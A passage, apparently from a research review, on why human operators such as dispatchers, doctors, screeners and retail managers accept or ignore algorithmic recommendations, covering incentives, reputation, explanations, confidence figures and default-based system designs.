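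A little extra effort can matter even when the person receiving the advice gets the whole benefit. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Ben-David and colleagues (2025) with a banking app. The app warned customers that their balance was about to fall below zero, which would cost them a fee. Many did nothing, although they had no obvious reason to distrust the warning and nobody would have blamed them for acting on it. More customers responded when the messages were simpler.

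The same overview describes hotel managers who received price recommendations but could keep the old price with almost no effort. Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimate that the managers changed prices too seldom and lost revenue, even though they had information the algorithm lacked. The algorithm's recommendations were exaggerated to prompt more frequent changes. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the hotels' data. An experiment that made price changes easier for some managers would provide stronger evidence.

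### Paying people for better answers

In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate the prices of Airbnb rentals. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed for a prize. The two groups whose pay depended on results relied more on the algorithm's advice than the fixed-pay group.

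Older experiments found the opposite. Greiner and colleagues cite Arkes and colleagues (1986) and Ashton (1990), in which financial incentives seemed to make people try harder on their own instead of using the algorithm. Both results are possible because pay for accuracy makes a good answer more valuable wherever it comes from. People who trust the algorithm more than themselves will follow it more closely, while those who trust themselves more will put more effort into their own answer. Changes in trust since the 1980s may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed, and this explanation is untested.

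The Airbnb participants earned money for good estimates, so good advice about a rental price helped them directly. A contrail plan mainly helps people other than the dispatcher, so b for the dispatcher would stay close to zero even if the dispatcher trusted the software completely. The airline could change that by paying a bonus for each contrail plan released, but the dispatcher would then earn as much for a plan that leads into turbulence as for a good one. The Airbnb participants, by contrast, lost money if they followed bad advice. The bonus would have to depend on the quality of the decision, and dispatchers would also have to earn it for rejecting a bad plan.

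### Hiding reliance on AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether people use advice less when others can see them using it. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. The workers chose a category, saw the AI's answer and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. They earned $10, and an evaluator's scores helped decide who would be invited back to do similar work for $20.

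A randomly chosen third of the workers knew the evaluator would see only their final accuracy. The others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew the evaluator had been told to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
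| Images on which workers switched | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The small difference in initial accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the differences in switching and final accuracy are statistically significant. Workers whose switching was visible gave up good advice along with bad, rather than rejecting mainly the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated overturning 14% of the other group's switches at random, that group's accuracy fell by about as much as the actual gap in final accuracy between the groups.

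Almog told half of the workers whose switching was visible that the evaluator knew they all had strong records. This was meant to reassure them, but it made no detectable difference. Some workers later said the message raised the evaluator's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Their fear was realistic, at least if other evaluators thought as they did. Almog rehired some of the workers and asked 93 of them to score other workers' records. Each scorer was matched with a worker, more likely one they had scored highly, and earned more if that worker did well in the second job. On average, scorers added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

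Almog's model uses this penalty to work out when a worker should switch to the AI's answer. If we accept the figure of 85% for the AI's accuracy, a worker who wants only to be accurate should switch whenever they are less than 85% confident in their own answer. A worker who wants a high score from these evaluators should subtract the penalty of 0.36 and switch only below 49%. Someone who is 60% sure would then keep an answer that the AI could probably improve.

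These evaluators were choosing people for a job with AI, so they had little reason to care how well workers did without it. The penalty might be sensible for a job without AI. Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched more often probably gave worse answers unaided.

The experiment isolates the effect of visibility, though telling workers that an evaluator will see something also hints that it matters. Visibility can also encourage use. At Penda's clinics, managers told clinicians how they ranked on the alerts they left unresolved, and everyone knew that fewer was better. In Almog's model, too, people use AI more if they expect evaluators to reward it. An organisation that tracks the use of a tool without explaining what it wants may discourage people from using it.

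Image sorting is not high-stakes work, but doctors may have similar worries. Almog cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians read descriptions of other physicians and thought less of the clinical skills of those who relied on generative AI.

Operators may be blamed for looking unsure of themselves, but a dispatcher or doctor may worry more about what happens after an accident. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants more often before an election, which suggests that such worries matter. But as Almog points out, an election changes both how closely people watch a judge and what the judge stands to lose, so the finding cannot separate the effects of the two. In the published summary of their interviews, dispatchers did not give blame as a reason for ignoring recommendations, although people might prefer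 not to mention it.

### Misjudging how much the software knows

An operator who underestimates p will skip plans worth checking. Even after reading a recommendation, the operator can give it too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this by varying whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they had patient information that the AI lacked. The patient information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

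Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

An invented case shows how each error works. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 9, or 50%. Then the AI also flags pneumonia. If the AI has found separate evidence of the same strength, the chance rises to 90%, but a radiologist who underweights the AI might only triple the odds and stop at 75%. If the AI has reacted to the same shadow, the chance is still 50%, but a radiologist who treats its answer as independent evidence would wrongly raise it to 90%.

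The same person can therefore rely on an AI too little in one case and too much in another. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount valid findings. Urging them to trust the AI more would reduce underweighting but worsen double counting.

People who forecast demand make a related mistake. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in which people averaged their own forecast with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they knew anything the algorithm did not. Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 140 units, the software predicts 100, and the manager always takes the midpoint, 120. That is too low if the manager knows about a local festival that will push sales to 140, and too high if the manager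 has only a hunch and sales turn out to be 100.

Overconfidence is another cause that researchers have manipulated in experiments. In an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), described in the same overview, 34% of managers let an algorithm make hiring decisions for them, compared with 50% of managers who first learned how good their own choices had been. Both groups were offered the same algorithm, so the difference came from what managers knew about their own performance.

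Outside experiments, people seldom get such clear feedback. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) argue from a mathematical model that people in high-stakes jobs may never learn whether a machine is better than they are. A doctor who decides against a biopsy often doesn't find out whether the machine was right to recommend one. If doctors order fewer biopsies because they doubt the machine, they also get less of the evidence that could remove their doubts.

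### Aversion and appreciation

The belief that people distrust algorithms is older than modern AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that simple formulas often predicted better than clinicians, and clinicians did not believe it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes how such anecdotes gradually became conventional wisdom among researchers.

In the best-known experiments on algorithm aversion (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Almog therefore warned the Upwork workers in advance that the AI might miss images that looked easy, so that one bad answer would not discourage them from relying on it.

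In six experiments, Logg and colleagues found that ordinary people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five further experiments that mostly found the same preference. Only the label on the advice changed in these experiments, so the quality of the advice cannot explain the preference.

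These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. People who have never seen an algorithm fail may prefer it to a stranger's opinion, then lose confidence once they see an error. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Most operators face that choice, as did the students described earlier who bet on their own answers over the computer aid's.

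Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Aversion is more likely among dispatchers, doctors and judges than in a typical online experiment, because they are experienced, compare the software with their own judgement, and have usually seen it make mistakes.

Yet much of the adoption gap can be explained without aversion to algorithms. The oncologists in Toronto and the restaurant inspectors in Boston passed over good recommendations without being told which ones came from software. In the airline trial, software generated both the contrail plan and the ordinary one, so a dispatcher who disliked algorithms would have had little reason to prefer either.

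### What is still inferred

Researchers have isolated several causes by changing them at random, but mostly in simple tasks with little at stake.

| Possible cause | What researchers changed at random | What they have only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | How fast customers arrived in a joke-recommending task | That pressure makes doctors and dispatchers ignore advice that takes time to use |
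| Reward | Whether people earned more for better price estimates | That operators would accept more advice if they shared in a benefit to others |
| Reputation | Whether an evaluator could see workers switch to the AI's answer | That professionals use AI less to protect their standing |
| Blame after harm | Nothing in the experiments described here | That fear of lawsuits, audits or bad publicity changes what operators accept |
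| Misjudged accuracy | What radiologists saw, and what managers knew about their own performance | That operators in other high-stakes jobs make the same errors |
| Dislike of algorithms | The label on identical advice | That this dislike causes overrides at work |

An airline could test two of these causes together. It could make contrail plans easier to handle for a random half of its dispatchers, and reward a separately chosen random half for sound decisions about the plans, whether they accept or reject them. The changes need testing in combination because making a plan easier to check may not help if the dispatcher gains nothing from it, and a small reward may not help if checking takes too long. The software should also record whether a dispatcher opened each plan.

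## Whether explaining a recommendation gets it used

Dispatchers in the airline trial could not see how high the contrail regions reached, so they could not tell why a plan changed altitude in mid-flight. An explanation might have helped, but the word covers at least four different things. For a contrail plan they might look like this, with invented figures:

| What the operator learns | Example |
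|---|---|
| Why the system chose the plan | Contrails are likely to last between 34,000 and 37,000 feet |
| How the plan differs from the usual one | 2,000 feet lower for an hour, 40 kg more fuel, same arrival time |
| How sure the system is | Aircraft left a visible contrail after 8 of 10 similar forecasts |
| Why the goal matters | Contrails that last through the night warm the planet |

Researchers have mostly tested explanations of why a system chose something and how sure it was. An explanation of why the system has a particular goal is the same for every flight, so it can't help a dispatcher tell a good plan from a bad one, though it may give the dispatcher a reason to look at the plan at all.

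### More acceptance and better decisions

An explanation can lead operators to accept more recommendations without improving their decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them good, and a correct decision means accepting a good one or rejecting a bad one.

| | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 2 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 60 | 15 | 65 |
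| Explanation that is easy to check | 60 | 2 | 78 |

With the persuasive explanation, the operator accepts 75 recommendations instead of 50. Of the 25 additional recommendations, 12 are good and 13 are bad, so the operator makes one more mistake overall. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would still prefer this explanation to the easy-to-check one, with which the operator accepts 62.

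Persuasion does help an operator who wasn't telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepts half of these recommendations at random gets 50 decisions right, and would get 65 right if persuaded to accept three quarters of them. An explanation's effect therefore depends on how good the advice is and how well the operator was already judging it, and asking people whether they trust the system doesn't measure either.

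### Fashion staff who used an opaque model more

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where staff decide how many products to send to each store. The experiment compared two models that performed about equally well, one whose workings staff could follow and one that was opaque. When staff felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque model and performed better with it.

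To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, 10 of whom made these decisions. They concluded that staff who could see how the model worked overestimated how well they understood it and rejected its recommendations as a result. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

In a hypothetical case, a simple model recommends sending each store what it sold over the past three weeks, plus 10%. A planner who can see this rule remembers that one of those weeks was rainy and raises the number. But the 10% may already cover normal variation such as rain, in which case the planner has counted it twice. If the model were opaque, the planner would have no visible rule to correct.

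Staff accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often, and performance was also higher with that model, so the interpretable model's recommendations that they rejected were probably better, on average, than what they did instead. But the experiment compared two models, rather than one model with and without an explanation, and models that perform similarly on average can give different advice about a particular store.

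Colleagues' involvement may also have helped the opaque model gain acceptance. In interviews, the researchers found that staff were more willing to accept its advice when people they respected had taken part in developing and testing it. MIT Sloan recommends this kind of involvement to managers. It is sensible to try, but the evidence comes from interviews at one company, and staff were not randomly assigned to have a respected colleague involved.

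*On Interpretability and Overreliance* concludes that interpretable models can also cause people to rely on them too much, to a degree that varies from model to model. Its experiment compared decisions made with an interpretable model and with an opaque one, controlling for what people believed beforehand. So showing people how a model works can make them either more or less likely to accept its recommendations. The fashion planners may have used the chance to overrule the model because they had years of experience to judge its rule against.

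### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Large language models can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, including a bad one. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how such reasons affect people who screen proposals for MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. In the study, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers decided which of 48 real submissions to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity challenge should go on to the next stage. They made some decisions alone. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, with or without a written rationale.

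GPT-4 produced the rationale the same way it produced the recommendation, by generating plausible text, so a screener who found the rationale convincing had learned little about how the model reached its answer.

Screeners who saw GPT-4's advice, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who didn't. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion (a matter of fact), screeners agreed just as often without a rationale as with one. On subjective criteria (matters of opinion), they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were affected as much as volunteers.

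Later versions of the study give more detail on the quality of the decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that screeners did better with AI advice than without it, but no better with a rationale than with the bare recommendation. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newest version found that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not, because screeners then rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The two versions differ on whether advice with a rationale is better than no advice, but in neither did adding a rationale to the recommendation improve decisions.

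Okoone, a consultancy, reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for screeners who worked alone. If those figures are right, the rationale hardly changed how much advice screeners accepted overall. It changed which advice they accepted, shifting acceptance towards recommendations to reject. A screener who is unsure about an unusual proposal gets a ready-made argument for turning it down, and nobody is likely to ask about the rejection later.

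The study counted a decision as correct if it matched the judgment of a panel of four experts, but they too were judging early ideas on limited information. A proposal they liked might have failed. The study therefore shows that rationales made screeners less likely to agree with the panel, but not that rationales led the programme to lose good projects.

Lane and colleagues think people stopped checking because the text sounded convincing. They tracked mouse clicks and found that when the advice was to fail a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often, particularly when it came with a rationale. That fits their account, but people may also click more because they already disagree and want evidence.

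### Telling people how sure the system is

A confidence figure takes less time to read than a paragraph of reasons. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) compared the two in a game. In it, 449 Americans ran an imaginary lemonade stand for two weeks of game time. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons and chose how many cups to make. From the third day, after making their choice, they saw the number an adviser recommended and could switch to it.

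All players got the same quality of advice, but the sentence accompanying it varied. Some were told it came from a human expert, and others that it came from an algorithm, with no explanation. A third version mentioned data from other lemonade stands, a fourth added the player's own sales and market demand, and a fifth combined the stand data with the words "with 90 percent certainty".

On the first day of advice, 73% of players who saw the certainty figure took the advice, compared with about 57% in the other groups. The advice was then perfect for several days, and once players had seen the results, the certainty figure no longer made them more likely to accept it. By day 7, acceptance averaged 85.5% and was lower with the certainty figure than with no explanation.

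On day 7 the forecast was sunny, the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody wanted any. The next day, acceptance fell by 41% among players with no explanation, by 21% among those who had seen the certainty figure, and by 16% among those who knew about the sales and demand data. The certainty figure may have prepared people for a mistake, since advice that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of failing at least once in five days.

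These differences only just passed the usual test of significance (P = 0.045 and 0.050), and the researchers compared several labels on several days, so one or two such results could be due to chance. The labels also gave players no way to check a particular day's number, and an adviser that was usually wrong could have used the same wording. More acceptance meant better decisions in this game only because Ben David and colleagues had made the advice nearly always right.

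A later change to the game let players have the algorithm set the number instead of choosing one themselves. Acceptance rose from 66% to 94%, a larger effect than any label had.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues that tested whether confidence figures help people reject bad advice. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when they saw its fluent prose explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the paper called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 the researchers changed the title and dropped the word "persuasion". In the revised statistics, the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.055).

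That result is suggestive and consistent with the MIT Solve experiment, but people shown the confidence figure still missed more than six in ten mistakes. A figure of 85% may help an operator choose which recommendations to check more closely, but it can't show what is wrong with them.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Many earlier experiments found that explanations did not stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people in those experiments had no reason to use the explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of a reading test in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Working through the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer.

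Finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but following a line someone has drawn through it takes seconds, and it's easy to see if the line crosses a wall.

Suppose an AI's answer is wrong 10% of the time and each wrong answer creates 30 minutes of extra work for the operator. Accepting every answer unchecked adds an average of three minutes per task. If doing the task without the AI takes ten minutes, it isn't worth doing just to catch mistakes. An explanation that lets the operator check the answer in one minute saves time, but the operator is better off ignoring one that takes five minutes to work through.

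In general, let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the operator's loss from accepting a wrong answer, e the effort of checking with the explanation, and t the effort of doing the task alone. If either kind of check would catch every mistake, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when

e < qL < t

The expected loss from accepting a recommendation unchecked is the chance that it is wrong times the harm a mistake would do. If that loss outweighs the time needed to do the task by hand, the operator would do the task anyway, so a quick explanation saves time without catching more mistakes. If the loss is smaller than the effort of checking the explanation, nobody will use the explanation.

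Vasconcelos and colleagues varied these quantities one at a time. When they made the task harder, which raises t, people used the explanations and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Over-reliance rose when they made the explanations harder to understand, which raises e, and fell when they paid a bonus for doing the task properly, which raises L. In further experiments, people gave up money for an AI's help with harder tasks, or for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. This is good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, at least in tasks with a right answer.

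The same argument may explain why rationales mattered only for subjective criteria at MIT Solve. A screener can look up whether a proposal meets a factual requirement, but checking whether an idea is promising enough means repeating the whole assessment, so it is tempting to accept a plausible rationale instead.

It also suggests that an explanation will work differently for people with different skills, because an expert can check it faster. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin, and reports that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports a similar split in skin cancer diagnosis, where non-experts tended to go along with the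 AI's mistakes and clinicians noticed them more often. Unlike a doctor, who can compare an explanation with the mark on the skin, a lay person may only be able to judge how well the explanation reads.

Vasconcelos and colleagues studied people who accepted AI recommendations too often. A busy dispatcher accepts them too rarely, because releasing the ordinary plan is easier. Making recommendations easy to check should help dispatchers too, but only if they gain something from finding the good contrail plans.

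### Showing the surroundings before the advice

Operators can also judge a recommendation from what they know about the situation. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh had online volunteers play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to send a probe down along a path that a computer had proposed. All of them saw six charts of the path, made a decision, learned what the computer recommended and then decided again.

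Before the charts, two thirds of the volunteers also saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms near the landing site and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Half of that group had to answer simple questions about what they saw. The researchers did not explain the computer's reasoning to anyone.

The computer was always right in one experiment and right 60% of the time in another, each with 90 people.

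When the computer was always right, people who had seen the surroundings on extra screens made better first decisions. But people without the screens changed their minds more often after hearing the recommendation. With or without the screens, people ended up agreeing with it about 90% of the time, so the screens made no detectable difference to the final decisions.

The screens helped people resist the computer when it was often wrong. People who knew the surroundings agreed with its wrong recommendations significantly less often (P = 0.0006), though even the lowest rate was around 40%. The overall rate of agreement did not change significantly, so anyone tracking only how often people accepted recommendations would have seen very little of the improvement. The improvement took more effort, which volunteers could make because they had no time limit.

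Two features of the experiment made the screens look more useful than they are. The computer failed only in certain weather, and one screen showed the weather, so the researchers had put the clue where people would look. Designers of real systems seldom know in advance what will cause a failure. People who saw the surroundings were also shown the computer's assessment of whether conditions were risky, which was always correct, even when its final recommendation was wrong. Some of them may have caught the error by noticing that the two conflicted, not by understanding the weather.

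Asking people to grade each of the six charts as good, bad or doubtful had no significant effect on their final agreement. It tended to make the task more demanding and frustrating, which is a drawback for anyone with many cases to review.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

Operators also have to want the explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. The registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), let participants follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan paid some participants more if the loans were repaid and paid the others the same amount either way.

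In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the prediction. But when they knew the explanation might involve race and gender, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip it.

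The likely reason is that the explanation could make participants reluctant to choose the most profitable option. Those who learned that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White were more likely to override it, even though following it would have earned them the most. Someone who never opens the explanation can take the bonus without facing that choice. When Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, such as whether their phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. The effort of reading cannot explain that, since it was the same for both.

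Still, more than half of participants skipped the explanation, and the conflict over pay accounts for only about ten percentage points of that. Most of those who skipped it must have had other reasons, such as lack of interest.

Here a good explanation lowered acceptance. The overrides were mistakes if the lender's goal was profit, but if the goal was to treat borrowers equally, the AI's advice was bad and the explanation revealed it. When an employer rewards staff for one goal and relies on an optional explanation to protect another, the staff with the most to lose will probably not open it.

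A second experiment removed the moral conflict and found a different problem. The AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, but the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%.

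A hypothetical case shows why it should have risen. Suppose 40% of borrowers with a high-risk rating default, and the officer rejects anyone whose risk is above 20%. Half of these ratings come from an employment gap and half from missed payments. At this point, an explanation that tells the officer which reason applies is useless, because the officer will reject the borrower either way.

Now the officer learns that the applicant spent the gap in training. If the gap caused the rating, the true risk is 10%, but if missed payments caused it, the risk is still 40%. Without the explanation, the officer has to use the average of 25% and rejects every such applicant. The explanation lets the officer approve the half whose risk is 10%.

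Participants valued the explanation 23.7% more when Chan walked them through this logic. The radiologists described earlier, who double-counted evidence, could have benefited from the same kind of help.

### What a busy operator could use

For a dispatcher with several flights waiting, the most promising explanation is a comparison with the usual plan. It could show both paths in the side view that the airline trial's researchers proposed and list the differences in fuel, arrival time and expected turbulence below. The dispatcher is already responsible for all three and can check them against the flight plan in seconds.

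The display has to show a plan's drawbacks too. A screen that shows only the contrails avoided would be a visual version of GPT-4's rationales, and it might persuade dispatchers to release plans they should have rejected. What the display highlights also matters, because pilots in the diversion study found it hard to ignore red marks even when they knew the problem was minor.

A list of the data the forecast used would help mainly when the dispatcher knows something new, such as a fresh report from a crew ahead. One line would be enough, for example the time of the weather forecast behind the plan. A confidence figure could help a dispatcher decide which of several contrail plans to open first, provided someone has checked the figure against satellite images. The climate argument belongs in training, because it doesn't change from flight to flight. It might make dispatchers care more about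 the result, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

None of these studies tested a comparison with the usual plan. The fashion company and MIT Solve are real workplaces, but the experiments there varied whether people could see the reasons behind a recommendation, not how busy they were. Research on self-driving cars comes a little closer to operators' work. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, reports that explanations in familiar concepts helped drivers predict what a vehicle would do in surprising situations. This is useful, but the drivers were predicting a machine's behaviour, not deciding whether to take its advice.

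An airline could run the missing test by giving the side view and the list of differences to a random half of its dispatchers. If the take rate without them is 15%, the test would need about 900 eligible flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, and more if dispatchers differ a lot in their habits. The American trial had about 2,400 eligible flights in total, so a test of this size is feasible.

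The airline should also look at plans that were no longer worthwhile by departure because the forecast had changed. If dispatchers with the new display release more of the good plans but no more of the outdated ones, the display has improved their judgement. If they release more of both, it has only made the plans more persuasive. There would be far fewer outdated plans than good ones, so this comparison would need a longer trial than measuring the take rate.

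## Changing the default, requiring review or automating the decision

Explanations don't help when a dispatcher never opens the contrail plan, but an airline can also change what the dispatcher has to do to accept or refuse it. The table lists five designs, starting with the one that leaves the dispatcher the most freedom.

| Design | How it would work for a contrail plan | If the dispatcher takes no extra step |
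|---|---|---|
| Better display | The screen compares the plan with the ordinary one | The ordinary plan goes out |
| Editable recommendation | The dispatcher can change part of the plan and keep the rest | The ordinary plan goes out |
| Required response | The dispatcher must accept the plan or give a reason for refusing | The flight waits |
| Default | The software has already selected the contrail plan | The contrail plan goes out |
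| Automatic execution with a veto | The software releases the plan unless the dispatcher stops it | The contrail plan goes out without anyone's approval |

### Zara's pricing screens

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides every week how far to cut prices. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, software that recommended prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the software elsewhere. In the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them, according to *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023).

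In the Zara sale, the software's median recommendation was no price cut, but managers' median cut was about 20%. Zara tied managers' pay to revenue, which the software maximised, so a lack of reward does not explain the difference. Managers seem to have kept to an older rule of cutting a price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. That rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a store has 100 coats left. At €50 it would sell 80 and take €4,000, while at €35 it would sell all 100 and take only €3,500.

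Zara's screens emphasized stock and speed of sales, so the company changed them twice. In 2011 it added a revenue score, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. This made no detectable difference. In 2012 it added the manager's own score from the same week a year earlier. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own stores. A manager can't tell much from a score of 43 alone, but can see that something is going wrong if last year's score was 47.

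Zara changed everyone's screen at once, so the estimate assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The effect also varied among franchise managers. The quarter who had followed the fewest recommendations improved by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed the most fell by 4.7. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme on a second measurement.

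A better display is cheap and takes no authority away from the operator, but operators can ignore it. Even with the improvement, franchise managers would have turned down more than 40% of recommendations. A prominent number can also draw attention away from things the screen leaves out, as the focus on stock did at Zara.

### Advice that people can adjust

People may accept more advice if they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to forecast 20 high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants had to choose between using their own forecasts for the whole task and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

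When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them relied on the model.

A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied how much they could change the model's output. Of those who could not change it, 47% chose the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could change it by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively. A change of two percentiles makes little difference when the model is off by 17.5, so participants seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was.

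This is encouraging, but dispatchers in the airline trial could already adjust plans by hand, and they still didn't choose most of the contrail plans. They also decided flight by flight, so nobody asked them to commit to the software in advance. The trial wasn't a fair test of editing, because it lacked ocean-track features, which made contrail plans harder to adjust on the routes where dispatchers most needed to adjust them.

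People who are allowed to edit a model's recommendations can remove their benefit. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who could freely change the model's forecasts moved them by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with about 5 for those who had chosen to use the model with a limit on changes. The limit has to suit the task. Rounding a drug dose by 2% is usually harmless, but changing a flight's altitude by 2,000 feet can put it back into the humid air that the plan was meant to avoid. An editing tool for contrail plans would therefore need to recalculate the contrail forecast after every change.

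### Making operators respond

Requiring operators to respond to a recommendation addresses the problem of those who never look at it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert of this kind for doctors treating patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert opens with a suitable order already ticked. It stays open until the doctor accepts the order, postpones the decision until the next visit, or overrides the recommendation and chooses a reason from a list, such as a plan to measure the blood pressure again.

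Interrupting prescribers changes some decisions. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial in which an alert about blood thinners appeared before the prescriber had finished placing a questionable order. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts, or 34.2%. The researchers credit this to testing the alerts with users and limiting them to cases where experts clearly agreed. The rate does not show how many of the other 160 orders should have been changed.

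Requiring a response also lets researchers distinguish operators who refuse a recommendation from those who never saw it, which the American trial could not do.

Requiring a response to alerts takes up doctors' time and attention. If a doctor gets 30 alerts in a shift and each takes 20 seconds, they take ten minutes in total. If the alerts are poor, most of that time goes to cases that needed no change. A doctor in a hurry will also learn which reason closes the window fastest. Requiring a response does not ensure that anyone thinks about the alert, as Penda found when clinicians acknowledged red alerts and left their notes unchanged.

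### Orders that go ahead unless someone objects

Changing a default can have a much larger effect. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of hospital studies, reports that doctors at one hospital ordered a count of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding, for only 7% of patients after a transfusion. The figure rose to 59.4% when the hospital made the count the default, and fell back to 7.5% when the hospital reversed the change to test its effect.

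That reversal is strong evidence that the default caused the rise and that doctors had not adopted the habit. All nine default changes in the review moved orders in the intended direction, although three of the studies were at serious risk of bias.

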